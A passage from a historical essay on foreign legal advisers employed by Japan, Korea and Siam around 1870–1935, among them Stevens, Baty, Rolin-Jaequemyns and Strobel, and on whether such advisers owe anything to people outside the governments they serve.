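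Money and medals are weak evidence of what Denison wrote, since governments reward people for many reasons. The tributes are better evidence, because they came from men who had worked with him and had no obvious need to flatter an American after his death.

The ministers' own knowledge probably mattered more than any of this. Inoue Kaoru had struggled with English at his own conference, but by 1905 both Komura and Kaneko, who was lobbying President Theodore Roosevelt for Japan, had studied law at Harvard. They could read Denison's drafts and see what each clause conceded, so they could trust him more safely than Etō Shinpei could have trusted a French jurist in 1873.

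Denison's nationality was the remaining risk. He kept his American friends, including former New Hampshire senator William Chandler and Chandler's son, a naval officer. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, when Rear Admiral Charles Sperry was preparing to take an American battle fleet to Japan in 1908, he began by writing Denison a long letter. Such contacts were useful to Tokyo as long as Denison was loyal. There is no sign that he abused them, but he also seems never to have faced a choice like Boissonade's in 1887.

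## Stevens and Baty: advisers who served Japan's expansion

Durham White Stevens, another American in Japanese service, went to Seoul in 1904 as diplomatic adviser to the Korean government. Japan had picked him, and Japanese troops were in Korea when its government agreed to employ him. Korean emigrants killed him in San Francisco less than four years later. Thomas Baty, the English lawyer who took over Denison's work in 1916, supplied arguments that Japan used to defend its seizure of Manchuria. Both men served the Japanese government loyally, at the expense of people in Korea and China.

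### Stevens before Korea

President Ulysses Grant sent Stevens to Tokyo in 1873 as secretary of the American legation. He served there for ten years under John Bingham, the minister who recommended Denison. Bingham then used his influence to get Stevens a post at Japan's legation in Washington. In the winter of 1884–85, Stevens went to Korea with Inoue Kaoru to negotiate over the killing of Japanese residents. He later handled protocol at Inoue's treaty conference and helped Mutsu Munemitsu on the treaty with Mexico.

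Stevens defended Japan in the *North American Review* when it went to war with China in 1894. He argued that Chinese conservatism was holding Korea back and that more Japanese influence there would bring reform. By 1904 he had worked for Japan for over twenty years. That October the Japanese government gave him his fourth decoration, and in November he became Korea's adviser.

### The agreement of August 1904

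On 22 August 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Japan and Korea signed an agreement in Seoul that led to Stevens's appointment. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904) required Korea to employ a Japanese subject as financial adviser and a foreigner as adviser to the foreign office, both recommended by Japan. Korea was to deal with all important foreign business only "after his counsel being taken", referring to the foreign office adviser. A third article required Korea to consult Japan before making treaties with other powers.

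In *Mr. Griscom to Mr. Hay*, Lloyd Griscom, the American minister in Tokyo, sent Washington the agreement along with the Japanese foreign minister Komura Jutarō's explanation that the third article would not affect existing treaties or foreigners' concessions in Korea, or interfere with their legitimate business. Griscom raised no objection. He noted that the financial adviser, Megata, was a Harvard graduate, and that Stevens needed no introduction to the State Department. Japan probably gained from Stevens's nationality, since an American at Korea's foreign office was less likely than a Japanese official to worry Washington.

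### What changes when a stronger state picks the adviser

On paper, Korea had to consult Stevens but did not have to follow his advice. Siam's General Advisers also had only an advisory role, but Siam chose them and could let their contracts lapse. Korea had to accept a nominee of Japan, the country it had most reason to fear, and the articles on its two advisers set no length of service and gave Korea no right to replace them.

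The duty to consult also worked differently in Korea. A minister who trusts his adviser gets better advice by showing him everything. But Korea had to show its important foreign business to Stevens, whose career and honours had come from Tokyo, so he would see any plan to resist Japan before Korea could act on it. Even if he had reported nothing, Korean officials could not have prepared such a plan with his help.

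Owen Denny, an American whom China chose to advise Korea in the 1880s, took Korea's side against China. Stevens showed little sign of taking Korea's side against Japan. He ignored several requests to appoint a Korean consul in Hawaii, where Korean labourers had no representative of their own. In 1905, while Korea was his official employer, he issued a statement on the Japanese government's views on Japanese emigration to the United States. Early the next year he bet a Japanese official on how long Japan would take to annex Korea, which it did in 1910. The official said three years and Stevens said five.

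Stevens did not always follow Tokyo: Japan wanted to stop Koreans from emigrating to Hawaii, but he was at first willing to discuss reopening the route with the sugar planters. Still, he was prepared to bet that Korea, the country he was advising, would disappear. South Korea's veterans' ministry alleges that Japan also paid him tens of thousands of dollars for propaganda in America, though the case against him doesn't depend on this.

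### How Korea lost the power to choose anyone else

On 17 November 1905 Japan took over Korea's diplomacy, on which Stevens had gone to Seoul to advise. The *Convention between Japan and Korea, 1905* (1905), in "The World and Japan" Database, gave the foreign ministry in Tokyo "control and direction" of Korea's external relations. A Japanese resident-general in Seoul would take charge of diplomatic affairs, according to the English text published by the American Office of the Historian.

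To put his country's case abroad, the Korean emperor had to go around these arrangements, and in 1907 he sent envoys to the Peace Conference at The Hague. *Japanning of Korea*, a 1908 press report in Papers Past, calls this a breach of the 1905 convention and says it hastened the Japanese move to force him from the throne. The new agreement of 24 July 1907, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, banned Korea from engaging any foreigner without the resident-general's consent and cancelled the 1904 article on the financial adviser. Japan no longer needed such an adviser, because Korea now had to appoint the Japanese officials whom the resident-general recommended.

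The ban mattered more than the choice of Stevens because a country with a bad adviser can usually seek a second opinion, as the Japanese government could in 1887 when Boissonade and the Foreign Ministry disagreed. After July 1907, Korea could not legally hire a foreign lawyer to challenge anything Japan did.

### The killing in San Francisco

Stevens travelled to the United States in March 1908. By one account he was going home to see his family and take a holiday, but Bunk History's *'I Decided To Kill Him And Kill Myself'* says Japan had sent him to spread propaganda. He could have done both, and he spoke up for Japan when he landed. In an interview published on 21 March, he said Japan was doing for the Koreans "what the United States is doing in the Philippines", a comparison that HistoryNet considers accurate. He also said that ordinary Koreans were benefiting from Japanese protection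 and that Korea was not fit for independence.

Two Korean associations in the city met to discuss the interview. On 22 March four men confronted Stevens at the Fairmont Hotel, asked whether the newspaper had quoted him correctly, and beat him with chairs when he stood by his words. The next morning two other Koreans, Jeon Myeong-un and Jang In-hwan, went separately to the ferry terminal to attack him. Jeon fired at Stevens and missed, then struck him in the face with the revolver. Jang then shot Stevens twice in the back and also hit Jeon. Stevens died on 25 March. A jury convicted Jang of second-degree murder that December, and the court dropped the charges against Jeon for lack of evidence.

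In the explanation given in KNAMF's *Jeon Myeong Woon*, Jeon calls Stevens a "lackey" who had declared that Koreans welcomed Japanese rule. In newspaper interviews both men also called him a traitor to Korea. The word fits his official position, but he had faithfully served Japan's government since 1883. Stevens's own interview did particular harm because he was the adviser to the Korean government. American readers would have discounted the same praise of Japan from a Japanese official.

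### Baty and the rule of effective control

Japan hired Baty openly as its own adviser, without this deception. At the Grotius Society, a group of international lawyers in London, Baty got to know a Japanese diplomat who was looking for Denison's successor. Baty applied in February 1915, reached Tokyo in May 1916 and then mostly wrote opinions inside the ministry. Oxford had passed Baty over for its chair of international law in 1911, but offered Baty the post after the holder died in 1922. Baty stayed in Tokyo and, after several contract renewals, became a permanent employee in 1928.

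Baty had the offer of an Oxford chair and did not need to please the ministry for the salary. Baty seems to have believed in the work, which is odd for a pacifist who also published feminist books under the name Irene Clyde. Some historians connect Baty's feminism with this support for Japan, since Baty at first idealised the country as a society open to feminine values.

Baty's theory of recognition proved useful to Japan. Recognition is the act by which one government accepts another, or a new state, as a legal equal. Governments often grant only de facto recognition, a provisional form that lets them deal with a new regime without fully accepting it. Baty rejected this form because it let governments do business with people while denying that they were a government. He argued that whoever actually controlled a territory should receive recognition, whatever their constitution or politics,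 and that recognition should be final. The rule would have appealed to officials who remembered how long the treaty powers had asked Japan to prove it was civilised.

Applied to China, the same rule took away more than it gave. Japanese troops occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, after an explosion on a Japanese-run railway on 18 September 1931. In March 1932 the new state of Manchukuo was proclaimed there under Japanese protection. China complained to the League of Nations that Japan had violated its sovereignty. Baty's answer went roughly as follows:

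1. A state exists only where a government has effective authority.
2. No Chinese government had such authority over the country as a whole.
3. China therefore did not meet the test of a state and could not complain of a violation of its sovereignty.
4. Manchukuo had a government in control of its territory, so other states should recognise it.

Baty developed the point about China in an article of 1934 with the title "Can an Anarchy be a State?".

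The second step had some truth, because rival armies had fought over China for years. The fourth is much weaker. The Japanese army held Manchuria, so a strict test of control would make Japan the territory's ruler, not an independent Manchukuo. The test also rewards an invader, who can drive out a government and then cite its absence. Japan had itself treated China as a state when it signed the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, promising to respect China's territorial and administrative integrity. Baty could reply that a state may collapse after others have recognised it, but China was better organised in 1931 than in 1922.

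### How much Japan relied on the argument

The League sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate. The historian Peter Oblas, who has written several studies of Baty, finds Baty's reasoning in Japan's defence before the League and in its response to the commission's report. Besides making theoretical arguments, Japan challenged the commission's evidence. In a reply held in LSE's collections, it complained that the commission had used information whose sources Japan could not check, especially on the events of 18 September and the founding of Manchukuo.

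The League was not persuaded and affirmed China's sovereignty over the region in February 1933. The army had also acted without waiting for a legal opinion. Baty's work mattered mainly because it gave Japanese diplomats a respectable explanation to offer abroad, one they may have believed themselves.

The ministry also took advice from Tachi Sakutarō, a leading Japanese international lawyer. *Tachi Sakutaro and the Manchukuo Recognition Problem* (Kawazoe, 2013) examines his letters. In print, Tachi justified Japan's unilateral recognition of Manchukuo, but in private letters to Makino Nobuaki, the Emperor's closest adviser, he gave a legal judgment that contradicted this. Even his published article included indirect criticism and suggested that Japan avoid acting alone too much. Baty was thus more convinced of Japan's case than his Japanese colleague was, although people usually fear that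 a hired foreigner will be less committed.

### Ray against Escarra

In 1933 two French jurists argued the Manchurian case in public, in what Molodiakov (2019), in *Japan's Continental Policy as seen from France*, calls a "lawyers' duel". The Carnegie foundation's European centre in Paris first invited Jean Escarra, who had advised successive Chinese governments from 1921 to 1929 and helped write China's civil code. He gave six lectures in January and February. The centre then invited Jean Ray to give six lectures, which he delivered between March and May. Ray had taught law in Tokyo, had advised the Japanese Foreign Ministry for about eight years in all, and was then advising Japan's embassy in Paris.

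Escarra said he spoke for himself, as an independent expert in international law. Molodiakov doubts that many listeners believed him. Ray said he would present Japan's position "not as a judge but as a witness", although he was a paid adviser. He admitted that his work had brought him into almost daily contact with Japanese policy for fifteen years, so his audience knew better than Escarra's how far to discount his views.

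Escarra and Ray disagreed first about whether Manchuria belonged to China. Escarra pointed out that even after the Chinese empire fell in 1911, Japan had settled its rights in Manchuria with China's national governments. Ray called Chinese sovereignty there a fiction and argued that Japan had destroyed only the rule of the Zhang family, the warlords who held the region. He also cited the special treaties that foreign powers had imposed on China as a sign that China had a peculiar legal status. By that reasoning, Japan had also been less than sovereign until 1899.

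Escarra accepted that Japan had some valid treaty rights, above all over the South Manchuria Railway. But he thought these could not justify the attack, and that Japan should first have tried mediation or arbitration. He added that the Lytton report had found a detailed Japanese plan of operations and no Chinese plan to attack. Ray conceded that Japan had a plan, but said any competent general staff would have had one. Ray argued that Japan had intervened to protect its rights and so had not broken the 1928 pact in which states renounced war. Escarra thought Japan's best legal argument was based on the Chinese boycott of Japanese goods, but answered that a boycott was a way of resisting armed force.

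Escarra had the stronger argument on the central point. Even if Ray was correct about every right Japan held in Manchuria, a railway concession did not entitle Japan to set up a new state there. Molodiakov, who declines to judge the law, thinks the legal arguments on both sides decided nothing and served the two governments' campaigns. The lectures at least let a French audience hear a competent opponent answer each case.

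### Baty after 1941

Baty kept writing opinions for Japan after full-scale war with China began in 1937, and five times gave 1,000 yen to funds for the families of dead Japanese soldiers. Japan became dangerous for other Britons. In August 1940 a British minister told the House of Commons that Japan still held six British subjects under arrest and that another had died (UK Parliament, *Japan British Subjects Detention*). When Japan froze foreigners' assets in July 1941, it exempted Baty as a government employee.

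That December, Japan and Britain went to war. The British embassy was arranging repatriation, but Baty chose to stay. Age and habit must have played a part in the decision, as Baty was 72, had lived in Japan for 25 years and shared a home there with a sister, Anne. Conviction also played a part, since Baty defended Japan's conquests as a response to Western imperialism in Asia. The ministry kept paying Baty. Shinya Murase, an international lawyer who has studied Baty's career, dates the end of the first period of formal service to 1941, while Oblas finds that Baty still attended the ministry and wrote for it during the war. Baty also wrote for Japanese newspapers on British and American affairs.

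After Japan surrendered, the British Foreign Office considered prosecuting Baty for treason. Investigators first thought the wartime work was minor, then found Japanese records showing that Baty had kept receiving official papers. The government's lawyers still advised against a trial, citing Baty's age and the circumstances of the employment. In September 1946 Britain instead withdrew Baty's passport facilities and consular protection, which ended a plan to open a law practice in Bombay. Baty died in Japan in 1954, and the prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, spoke at the funeral.

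### Whether an adviser owes anything to outsiders

A lawyer does not wrong the other side by arguing for an unpopular client, and Baty and Ray could defend their work on the same grounds. They did not command the army in Manchuria, China had its own lawyers, and the League gave the ruling. If advisers had to weigh the interests of everyone their clients dealt with, governments would have little reason to hire them, and weak governments would lose the most.

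This defence assumes that the other side can answer and that someone impartial will decide. In Paris, Escarra could answer Ray, or at least put the opposite case to the same public. Nobody outside the ministry could answer Baty's confidential opinions, although China could contest the arguments once Japan used them in Geneva. The League could decide against Japan but could not make it leave Manchuria.

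The opposite view is that a contract cannot cancel what people already owe to others. A government that has no right to invade its neighbour does not gain one by hiring a lawyer, and a lawyer who knowingly helps it shares the blame. The British government took a version of this view when it considered whether Baty's contract with an enemy state was treason. But the allegiance in question was owed to Britain, and the Chinese people who suffered under the occupation had no comparable claim they could bring against him in court.

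How much blame an adviser deserves depends largely on whether he knowingly defended a poor legal case. Baty apparently believed the theory about China, and thought the League could have prevented the later war by accepting it. That makes him mistaken rather than dishonest, though perhaps culpably mistaken after so many years among people who wanted the theory to be true. Tachi is harder to excuse. He knew the legal case was poor and told someone close to the Emperor, which took some courage, but he still supported it in public. If he had refused, the government would probably still have recognised Manchukuo, but it would have had to defend the decision without the support of one of Japan's best-known international lawyers.

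An adviser can reasonably argue one side of a dispute that others will judge. It is much harder to defend helping a client take something from people who cannot reply, or vouching for a claim the adviser believes is false. Stevens has the weakest defence, because the Korean government was his official client.

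## Rolin-Jaequemyns, Siam's first General Adviser, 1892–1901

In 1892 Siam appointed Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian lawyer and the main founder of the Institute of International Law, as its first General Adviser. Siam could still choose its own senior adviser, which Korea could no longer do by 1904. Less than ten months after he reached Bangkok, French gunboats anchored in the city, and Siam soon had to give up all its territory east of the Mekong. He kept the post until 1901, and writers on Siam still disagree about how well he served the country.

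### Why Siam wanted a neutral

King Chulalongkorn's first close foreign advisers were English. Henry Alabaster, a former British consul, worked as his secretary and helped reorganise the government until he died in 1884. The Siamese then hired an English barrister, Mitchell Innes, but Numnonda writes that he was too aggressive and that the Siamese disliked him. By this time Siam's quarrel with France over the Mekong was getting worse. The King concluded that "things will be easier" with someone from a neutral country, who would alarm neither France nor Britain. Belgium was neutral by treaty and had no colony near Siam.

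*Of International Law, Semi-colonial Thailand, and Imperial Ghosts* (Singh, 2018) describes a similar policy on business concessions. Siam rarely granted large ones to Europeans, and when it did, it usually chose citizens of countries that could not threaten it. It also hoped for some protection, because these foreigners' governments could object if France seized land where they held contracts.

### A famous lawyer who needed a salary

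Rolin-Jaequemyns had been Belgium's interior minister from 1878 to 1884. Lawyers abroad knew him better for the journal of international law he had started with his friends Tobias Asser of Amsterdam and John Westlake of London, and for the Institute, which he and other leading jurists founded in Ghent in 1873. The Institute had studied extraterritoriality in Asia, and he had worked on the question, so he already knew the problem Siam most wanted to solve.

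Siam could hardly have attracted a jurist of Rolin-Jaequemyns's rank if he had not lost his money. According to Salmon's *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns*, he and his wife gave up most of their fortune to save a close relative from bankruptcy, and in his late fifties he had to look for paid work. He went to Egypt to practise before the mixed courts. There he met Prince Damrong, the King's half-brother, and agreed to help reform Siam's institutions. The Khedive, Egypt's ruler, wanted him as chief prosecutor of the mixed courts, but according to Walraet's *Rolin-Jaequemyns* (1948), he declined because he had already promised to help Damrong. Asser and Westlake were disappointed that he was leaving.

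Rolin-Jaequemyns came from neutral Belgium, but he had strong political views. He had gone to school in Paris, yet Genin (2016), in *L'institutionnalisation du droit international comme phénomène transnational (1869–1873)*, finds that he came to distrust France. In 1875 he argued that small and neutral states had a duty to speak for international law. He also thought a league of neutrals could prevent wars if it always sided with the victim. Genin notes that this theory suited Belgium by giving it a permanent role in world affairs. Siam wanted an adviser who would not alarm the French, but Rolin-Jaequemyns's views inclined him to stand up to them.

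He had another outside interest. Since 1890 he had been vice-president of the supreme court of the Congo Free State, the African territory that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled personally. In 1898, while Siam was paying him, he visited Japan and tried to interest its government in a treaty with the Congo. Walraet cites this as evidence of his patriotism. It did Siam no obvious harm, but the Siamese could fairly have asked whom he was representing.

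### Influence without power

Rolin-Jaequemyns described his post to Alphonse Rivier, a Swiss colleague from the Institute, in a letter of January 1895 that Salmon reproduces. He wrote that he could not give an order even to a policeman, and that his authority rested entirely on how much the Siamese valued his advice. But he added that ministers made their proposals to the King through him, so all the important business of every department passed through his hands, which he found very practical.

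It also gave him much more influence than his formal position suggests. He saw every major proposal before the King did and could advise the King on it. Stevens later had similar access to Korea's foreign business, but because Japan insisted on it. Chulalongkorn could end the arrangement whenever he liked, and kept it for nine years. He also set up a legislative council, at his adviser's suggestion, to prepare new laws, and Siam hired more Belgian lawyers to help reform its courts.

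### The French demands of 1893

France controlled Cambodia and Annam, the central part of Vietnam. It claimed that Annam had old rights over the Lao lands on the left, or eastern, bank of the Mekong, which Siam then held. The crisis developed in these steps:

1. On 12 March 1893 the French minister in Bangkok, Auguste Pavie, asked Siam to hand over the left bank. The King refused, on Rolin-Jaequemyns's advice and with encouragement from the British envoy, Henry Jones.
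2. In April French forces occupied Siamese posts east of the river, and the Siamese tried to retake them.
3. On 13 July two French gunboats fought their way past the fort at Paknam, at the mouth of the Menam (the Chao Phraya river), and went on to Bangkok.
4. On 20 July Pavie gave Siam 48 hours to accept an ultimatum. France wanted the left bank, the punishment of officials it blamed for the fighting, and large payments, including a deposit of three million francs.
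5. Siam accepted only part of the territorial demand, and France blockaded the river. On 29 July Siam gave in completely.

In its reply to the ultimatum, Siam pointed out that France had never defined the rights it claimed on the left bank, and that Siam had always been ready to give up any land where those rights were proved. Siam had also proposed international arbitration several months earlier. Because of the emergency, it now offered the left bank south of about the eighteenth parallel. Rolin-Jaequemyns very probably supplied the legal arguments. Pavie reported that the Siamese would have accepted the whole ultimatum if not for Rolin-Jaequemyns and Jones.

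Siam had a good legal case. A state that claims another's territory should at least explain its title, and an arbitrator could have examined both sides' documents. Rolin-Jaequemyns had also long taught that international law should accept a government that actually controls its territory, much the same principle that Baty later used to defend Manchukuo. This principle favoured Siam in March 1893, but after April it began to favour France, which had occupied some of the disputed posts.

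Some of his earlier writings were awkward for his new employer. Salmon quotes him as accepting that the law of the time treated "half-civilised" states differently from civilised ones, and that the great powers could intervene in Turkey for the sake of peace and humanity. He had also defended Germany's annexation of Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, partly because he thought France had started the war. France could use the same argument against Siam, since it blamed the Siamese for the fighting on the Mekong. Rolin-Jaequemyns could have answered that the great powers should intervene together and for the general good, while France was acting alone for its own benefit. But no other power was prepared to enforce this distinction. Even his friend Westlake, who sympathised with Siam, called the country "a semi-civilized buffer state" in a letter to him in 1894.

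Under the treaty of 3 October 1893, Siam gave up the left bank of the Mekong and the islands in the river. It also had to keep its troops and forts out of a 25-kilometre-wide strip along its own side, which Numnonda describes as lawless and disorderly. French troops occupied Chanthaburi, on Siam's eastern coast, as security for Siam's compliance, and they were still there ten years later.

### Whether he advised the King badly

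If Siam had accepted the first demand in March, it would still have lost the left bank, but it might have avoided the payments, the strip and the occupation of Chanthaburi. On this view, which Pavie held and which appears in some histories of the crisis, Rolin-Jaequemyns made a bad situation worse. His defenders can reply that an early concession might have encouraged France to ask for more. France kept asking for territory until 1907, when Siam gave up its Cambodian provinces.

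Rolin-Jaequemyns was probably right about the law but wrong about Britain's willingness to restrain France. The refusal made sense only if Britain was willing, and Jones's encouragement may have led him to think that it was. Denison's critics blamed him for a diplomatic misjudgement although he was a legal adviser, but the King expected Rolin-Jaequemyns to advise on foreign policy as well. A warning that Britain might stand aside would have been more useful than a good argument about title.

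After Paknam, the decisions that mattered were made in Europe. Jeshurun (1970) argues that the European powers weighed Siam's independence most deeply after July 1893, and that the British and French governments did so without reference to the Siamese government. In January 1896 Britain and France jointly guaranteed the Menam basin, the heart of the kingdom. *Salisbury, Rosebery, and the Survival of Siam* (2014) notes that historians generally date Siam's recovery from that guarantee. Both powers preferred an independent Siam to a shared border, and it is hard to see what an adviser in Bangkok could have added.

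Belgian accounts give him much more credit. Walraet says he inspired the policy that let Siam survive the crisis, and Focus on Belgium's *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, the most influential European in Thailand* credits him with negotiating a compromise with France that preserved the country's independence. But Siam signed the treaty after accepting an ultimatum under blockade, so "compromise" is too generous a description.

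### His complaint about Prince Devawongse

The treaty left many points in dispute, and much of the negotiating fell to the foreign minister, Prince Devawongse, another of the King's half-brothers. In June 1894 Rolin-Jaequemyns complained about him in a letter to his son, which Singh quotes from a biography by Walter Tips. He wrote that the prince was intelligent but not always firm. In conversations that Rolin-Jaequemyns did not attend, the prince gave up points the adviser had already made in writing, and he did not always understand "the value of words". According to the letter, the French then exaggerated his concessions and quietly congratulated him on freeing himself from his adviser's "tutorship".

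This complaint is partly fair, because a casual remark by a foreign minister can undo a carefully written note, and the French had every reason to record such a remark as an admission. Devawongse was negotiating in European legal terms with people who had grown up with them.

But the complaint also suggests that Rolin-Jaequemyns expected to control his client. If Prince Devawongse could not safely talk to the French alone, Rolin-Jaequemyns would have to attend every conversation, and the foreign minister would become little more than his spokesman. The French remark about "tutorship" was flattery meant to divide the two men, and it could only work if Devawongse already resented being supervised. Devawongse also knew, as Rolin-Jaequemyns did not, what the King and the other princes would accept. He was foreign minister for 38 years and had to go on dealing with France long after any adviser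 had gone home.

Devawongse may have been polite on purpose. A daughter of Prince Damrong later recalled that, ever since the gunboats entered the river, people in Siam had generally believed that "we only give the French an excuse to seize more territory by protesting". He may have let a point go because he thought winning it would do Siam too much harm.

The case in which she gave evidence shows the danger of this policy. In 1908 France sent Siam maps of its new border with Cambodia. French officers had drawn them because Siam had few surveyors of its own. One map put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, although the treaty said the border should follow the watershed, which in Thailand's view left the temple on the Thai side. Siam did not object, and Damrong thanked the French minister and asked for more copies. In 1962 the International Court of Justice treated this as acceptance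 and awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. One of the dissenting judges, Wellington Koo of China, thought the court had mistaken courtesy for consent. Rolin-Jaequemyns had died six years before the maps arrived, but he had feared this kind of mistake.

### The secret convention of 1897

The Anglo-French guarantee of 1896 did not cover the Malay Peninsula, where Siam bordered British territory. In April 1897 Siam signed a secret convention with Britain about the area. Siam promised not to cede land there to any other power and to get British consent before granting concessions, including licences to prospect for minerals. In return, Britain promised to help Siam resist any other power that tried to gain a foothold there.

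Strobel, the next General Adviser, thought this the most "deplorable document" Siam had ever signed. His criticism has some force, because Siam had given a veto over the area's development to Britain, the power most likely to expand into the peninsula. The secrecy made things worse, because Siam could not tell a German or French company why it had turned down an application. Rolin-Jaequemyns himself had written in 1869 that a state has a duty to refuse a concession if it might create a rival authority on its own soil, yet Siam now had to share decisions over part of its territory with a foreign government.

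The convention looks more reasonable in light of the events of 1893. Siam had learned that year that British sympathy was of little use without a commitment, and the convention gave it a written one for at least one region. Strobel also had a reason to describe the convention harshly, because he wanted Siam to give up four Malay states in a deal that would abolish it. Britain abandoned the convention under the treaty of 1909. Rolin-Jaequemyns held the senior advisory post when Siam signed the convention, so he shares the responsibility unless he advised against it.

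### Arbitration and the Japanese treaty

Siam did get an arbitration in these years, but against the United States. Marion Cheek, an American in the northern teak trade, had borrowed from the Siamese government and repeatedly failed to pay the interest, so the government seized his property. The United States took up the claim, and both sides agreed to let Sir Nicholas Hannen, a British judge in Shanghai, decide it. In March 1898 Hannen ruled against Siam and awarded Cheek's estate 706,721 ticals (the Siamese currency). Siamese officials had said Cheek broke a condition of his loan agreements, but Hannen was not satisfied that the agreements contained such a condition.

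Rolin-Jaequemyns still believed in arbitration. That November he suggested asking three leading international lawyers to interpret Siam's 1867 treaty with France, which dealt with Cambodia: Asser, the American John Bassett Moore, and Fyodor Martens, who later helped Denison write the Treaty of Portsmouth. He knew such people because he had kept up his European friendships from Bangkok. Rousseau (2021), in *From Bangkok to Lausanne*, uses an 1896 letter to a French colleague, Ernest Lehr, to show how closely these lawyers stayed in touch. The King almost appointed the three men, but France would not arbitrate. Singh thinks France was afraid of losing. It could also have reasonably objected to Asser, one of Rolin-Jaequemyns's closest friends. In any case, France already held most of what it had demanded and had little reason to risk it before a tribunal.

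Siam made more progress with Japan. In the treaty of 1898, Japan agreed to give up its new consular jurisdiction once Siam had reformed its law and courts. The arrangement was still unequal, but according to Singh, no other power had yet accepted such a clause.

### How others judged him

Ralph Paget, the British minister in Bangkok, much preferred Strobel, and reported in 1907 that Rolin-Jaequemyns by comparison had "neither the breadth of view nor the tact" to gain people's full confidence. Foreign diplomats naturally preferred an adviser who settled disputes quickly, and some of what they took for lack of tact may have been an unwillingness to give way. But the letter about Devawongse makes the criticism believable, because it shows that Rolin-Jaequemyns thought very little of the foreign minister's grasp of words, and he probably did not hide this well.

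Tips wrote *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns and the Making of Modern Siam* to correct what he considered ignorant and distorted views of the General Adviser. The publisher, White Lotus Books, says the biography is based on three thousand pages of private letters and diaries by Rolin-Jaequemyns and other Belgians. These papers are excellent evidence of what the adviser thought and did each day, but weaker evidence of whether he was right, because they present most disputes from his side. Devawongse might have described the 1894 talks very differently.

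In 1901 the Siamese government suggested that Rolin-Jaequemyns live in Europe and advise its diplomats there. He moved to Brussels in poor health and died in January 1902. The King had given him the title Chao Phraya Aphai Raja, reportedly the highest he ever granted a European. There is no sign that the King doubted his loyalty.

The King regretted that Rolin-Jaequemyns came from Belgium. In remarks from June 1902 that Numnonda quotes, he said that his adviser had seen every injustice Siam suffered but could not ask any country for help, because Belgium depended on Britain and France and Siam's troubles meant nothing to it. He believed that if Rolin-Jaequemyns had been American, the American government and people would have been concerned about what he was going through.

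In 1891 the King wanted an adviser from a country that would not worry France or Britain, but by 1902 he wanted one from a country that they would have to take seriously. He was right that Belgium could never have been that country. He may have expected too much of the United States, which had recently used its influence in Siam against him, on behalf of Cheek's estate. Of about 125 Americans living in Siam in the early 1900s, 113 did missionary work, and Washington had little reason to confront France over them.

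## Strobel and Westengard: territory exchanged for jurisdiction, 1903–1909

Between 1904 and 1909 Siam signed three treaties with France and Britain, giving up land on its borders and recovering much of its authority over foreigners in the country. Edward Strobel, the Harvard professor who succeeded Rolin-Jaequemyns as General Adviser, pushed through the first treaty and designed the other two. He died in January 1908, and his assistant, Jens Westengard, finished the last one. King Chulalongkorn said he had never seen a European or American as thoughtful and firm as Strobel. Yet Strobel offered Britain three Malay states about seven months before telling the King about the offer.

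### Why Siam chose an American

In the spring of 1902 the Siamese government told Phraya Suriya, its minister in Paris, to find a new adviser. According to Oblas's *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925*, Suriya considered a Dutchman but rejected him because he thought the man would be too self-centred and might conspire with the French for personal gain, since the Dutch were on such good terms with France. Suriya trusted Americans because their government had opposed the other powers' encroachments on China. He also expected American influence in Asia to grow after the war with Spain in 1898 and, like the King, hoped that an American adviser would win Siam sympathy in Washington. Numnonda quotes a simpler reason from Prince Devawongse, that "there is no danger from America of annexation".

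Suriya was judging a man's character by his country's foreign policy, and he overlooked the American annexation of the Philippines. But the Siamese government also looked into Strobel himself. The Siamese minister in Washington and the American secretary of state, John Hay, recommended him. He had been a diplomat in Madrid and Santiago and spoke five languages. The Siamese asked Hay, Suriya and the Crown Prince, then a student in London, to find out about his manners, and they interviewed him in Paris.

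Strobel's renewable two-year contract paid £3,000 a year, plus a house and travel expenses. He could advise the King directly, so ministers could not hold back advice they disliked. Westengard, a friend who had taught at the same law school, came to Siam in 1903 as his assistant.

### The three treaties

| Treaty | What Siam gave | What Siam received |
|---|---|---|
| France, February 1904 | Trat, with nearby islands and coast; French jurisdiction over Cambodians in Siam; a French say in public works in the Mekong valley | French withdrawal from Chanthaburi; agreed rules on whom France could register as protégés |
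| France, March 1907 | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon | Trat and Dan Sai; jurisdiction over France's Asian subjects, partly at once and partly in stages |
| Britain, March 1909 | Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis, with the Langkawi islands and southern Rahman; the right of British subjects to own land | Jurisdiction over all British subjects, with safeguards; the end of the secret convention of 1897; a £4 million railway loan at 4 per cent |

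The first treaty was the worst of the three for Siam. French troops were still in Chanthaburi, although Siam said it had met every condition for their departure. France signed a convention in October 1902 that would have removed them, but French colonial politicians opposed it and parliament never ratified it. France then asked for more. Suriya refused almost everything, and the French foreign minister, Delcassé, threatened to end the talks.

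Strobel stopped in Paris in November 1903, on his way to Bangkok, and made the negotiations friendlier. He saw no objection to the French claim over Cambodians in Siam. In Bangkok, he told the King and ministers that France would make harsher demands later if they refused it now. He took full responsibility for this advice and said he would resign if the government rejected it or it proved wrong.

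Strobel promised to resign if the King disagreed with him, which put pressure on a client who had spent more than a year replacing Rolin-Jaequemyns. A promise to resign if his advice proved wrong would have made him accountable instead. Siam accepted the advice and signed on 13 February 1904. France left Chanthaburi the next January but took Trat, further down the coast, so Siam had given up one piece of its territory to recover another. Events proved Strobel only partly right, though Numnonda says they vindicated him. France asked for more land within three years, even though Siam had given way.

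### Saying no to Britain

Paget, the British minister, liked Strobel's informal methods and praised him for replacing "tortuous dealings" with prompt and rational discussion. The British consul, W. R. D. Beckett, hoped Strobel would be easier to deal with than Prince Devawongse, but Numnonda shows in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* that Beckett was disappointed.

Britain wanted its subjects to be able to own land in Siam beyond the narrow limits set by the old treaties. Devawongse had offered this in northern Siam if Britain gave up the right of evocation there, which let a consul take a pending case out of a local court and decide it himself. London refused in April 1904. Koompirochana credits Strobel's arrival with opening the talks that led to the treaty of 1909, but Devawongse had already worked out the basic exchange of land rights for jurisdiction.

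Strobel increased Siam's demands, saying it would grant land rights only if British Asian subjects came under Siamese courts in all cases. In his view, extraterritoriality existed because Europeans and Siamese differed in race, customs and religion, so it made no sense for Asian neighbours such as the Shans. If such people could buy land and remain under their consuls' jurisdiction, Siam would have a large population "within the State, but not of the State".

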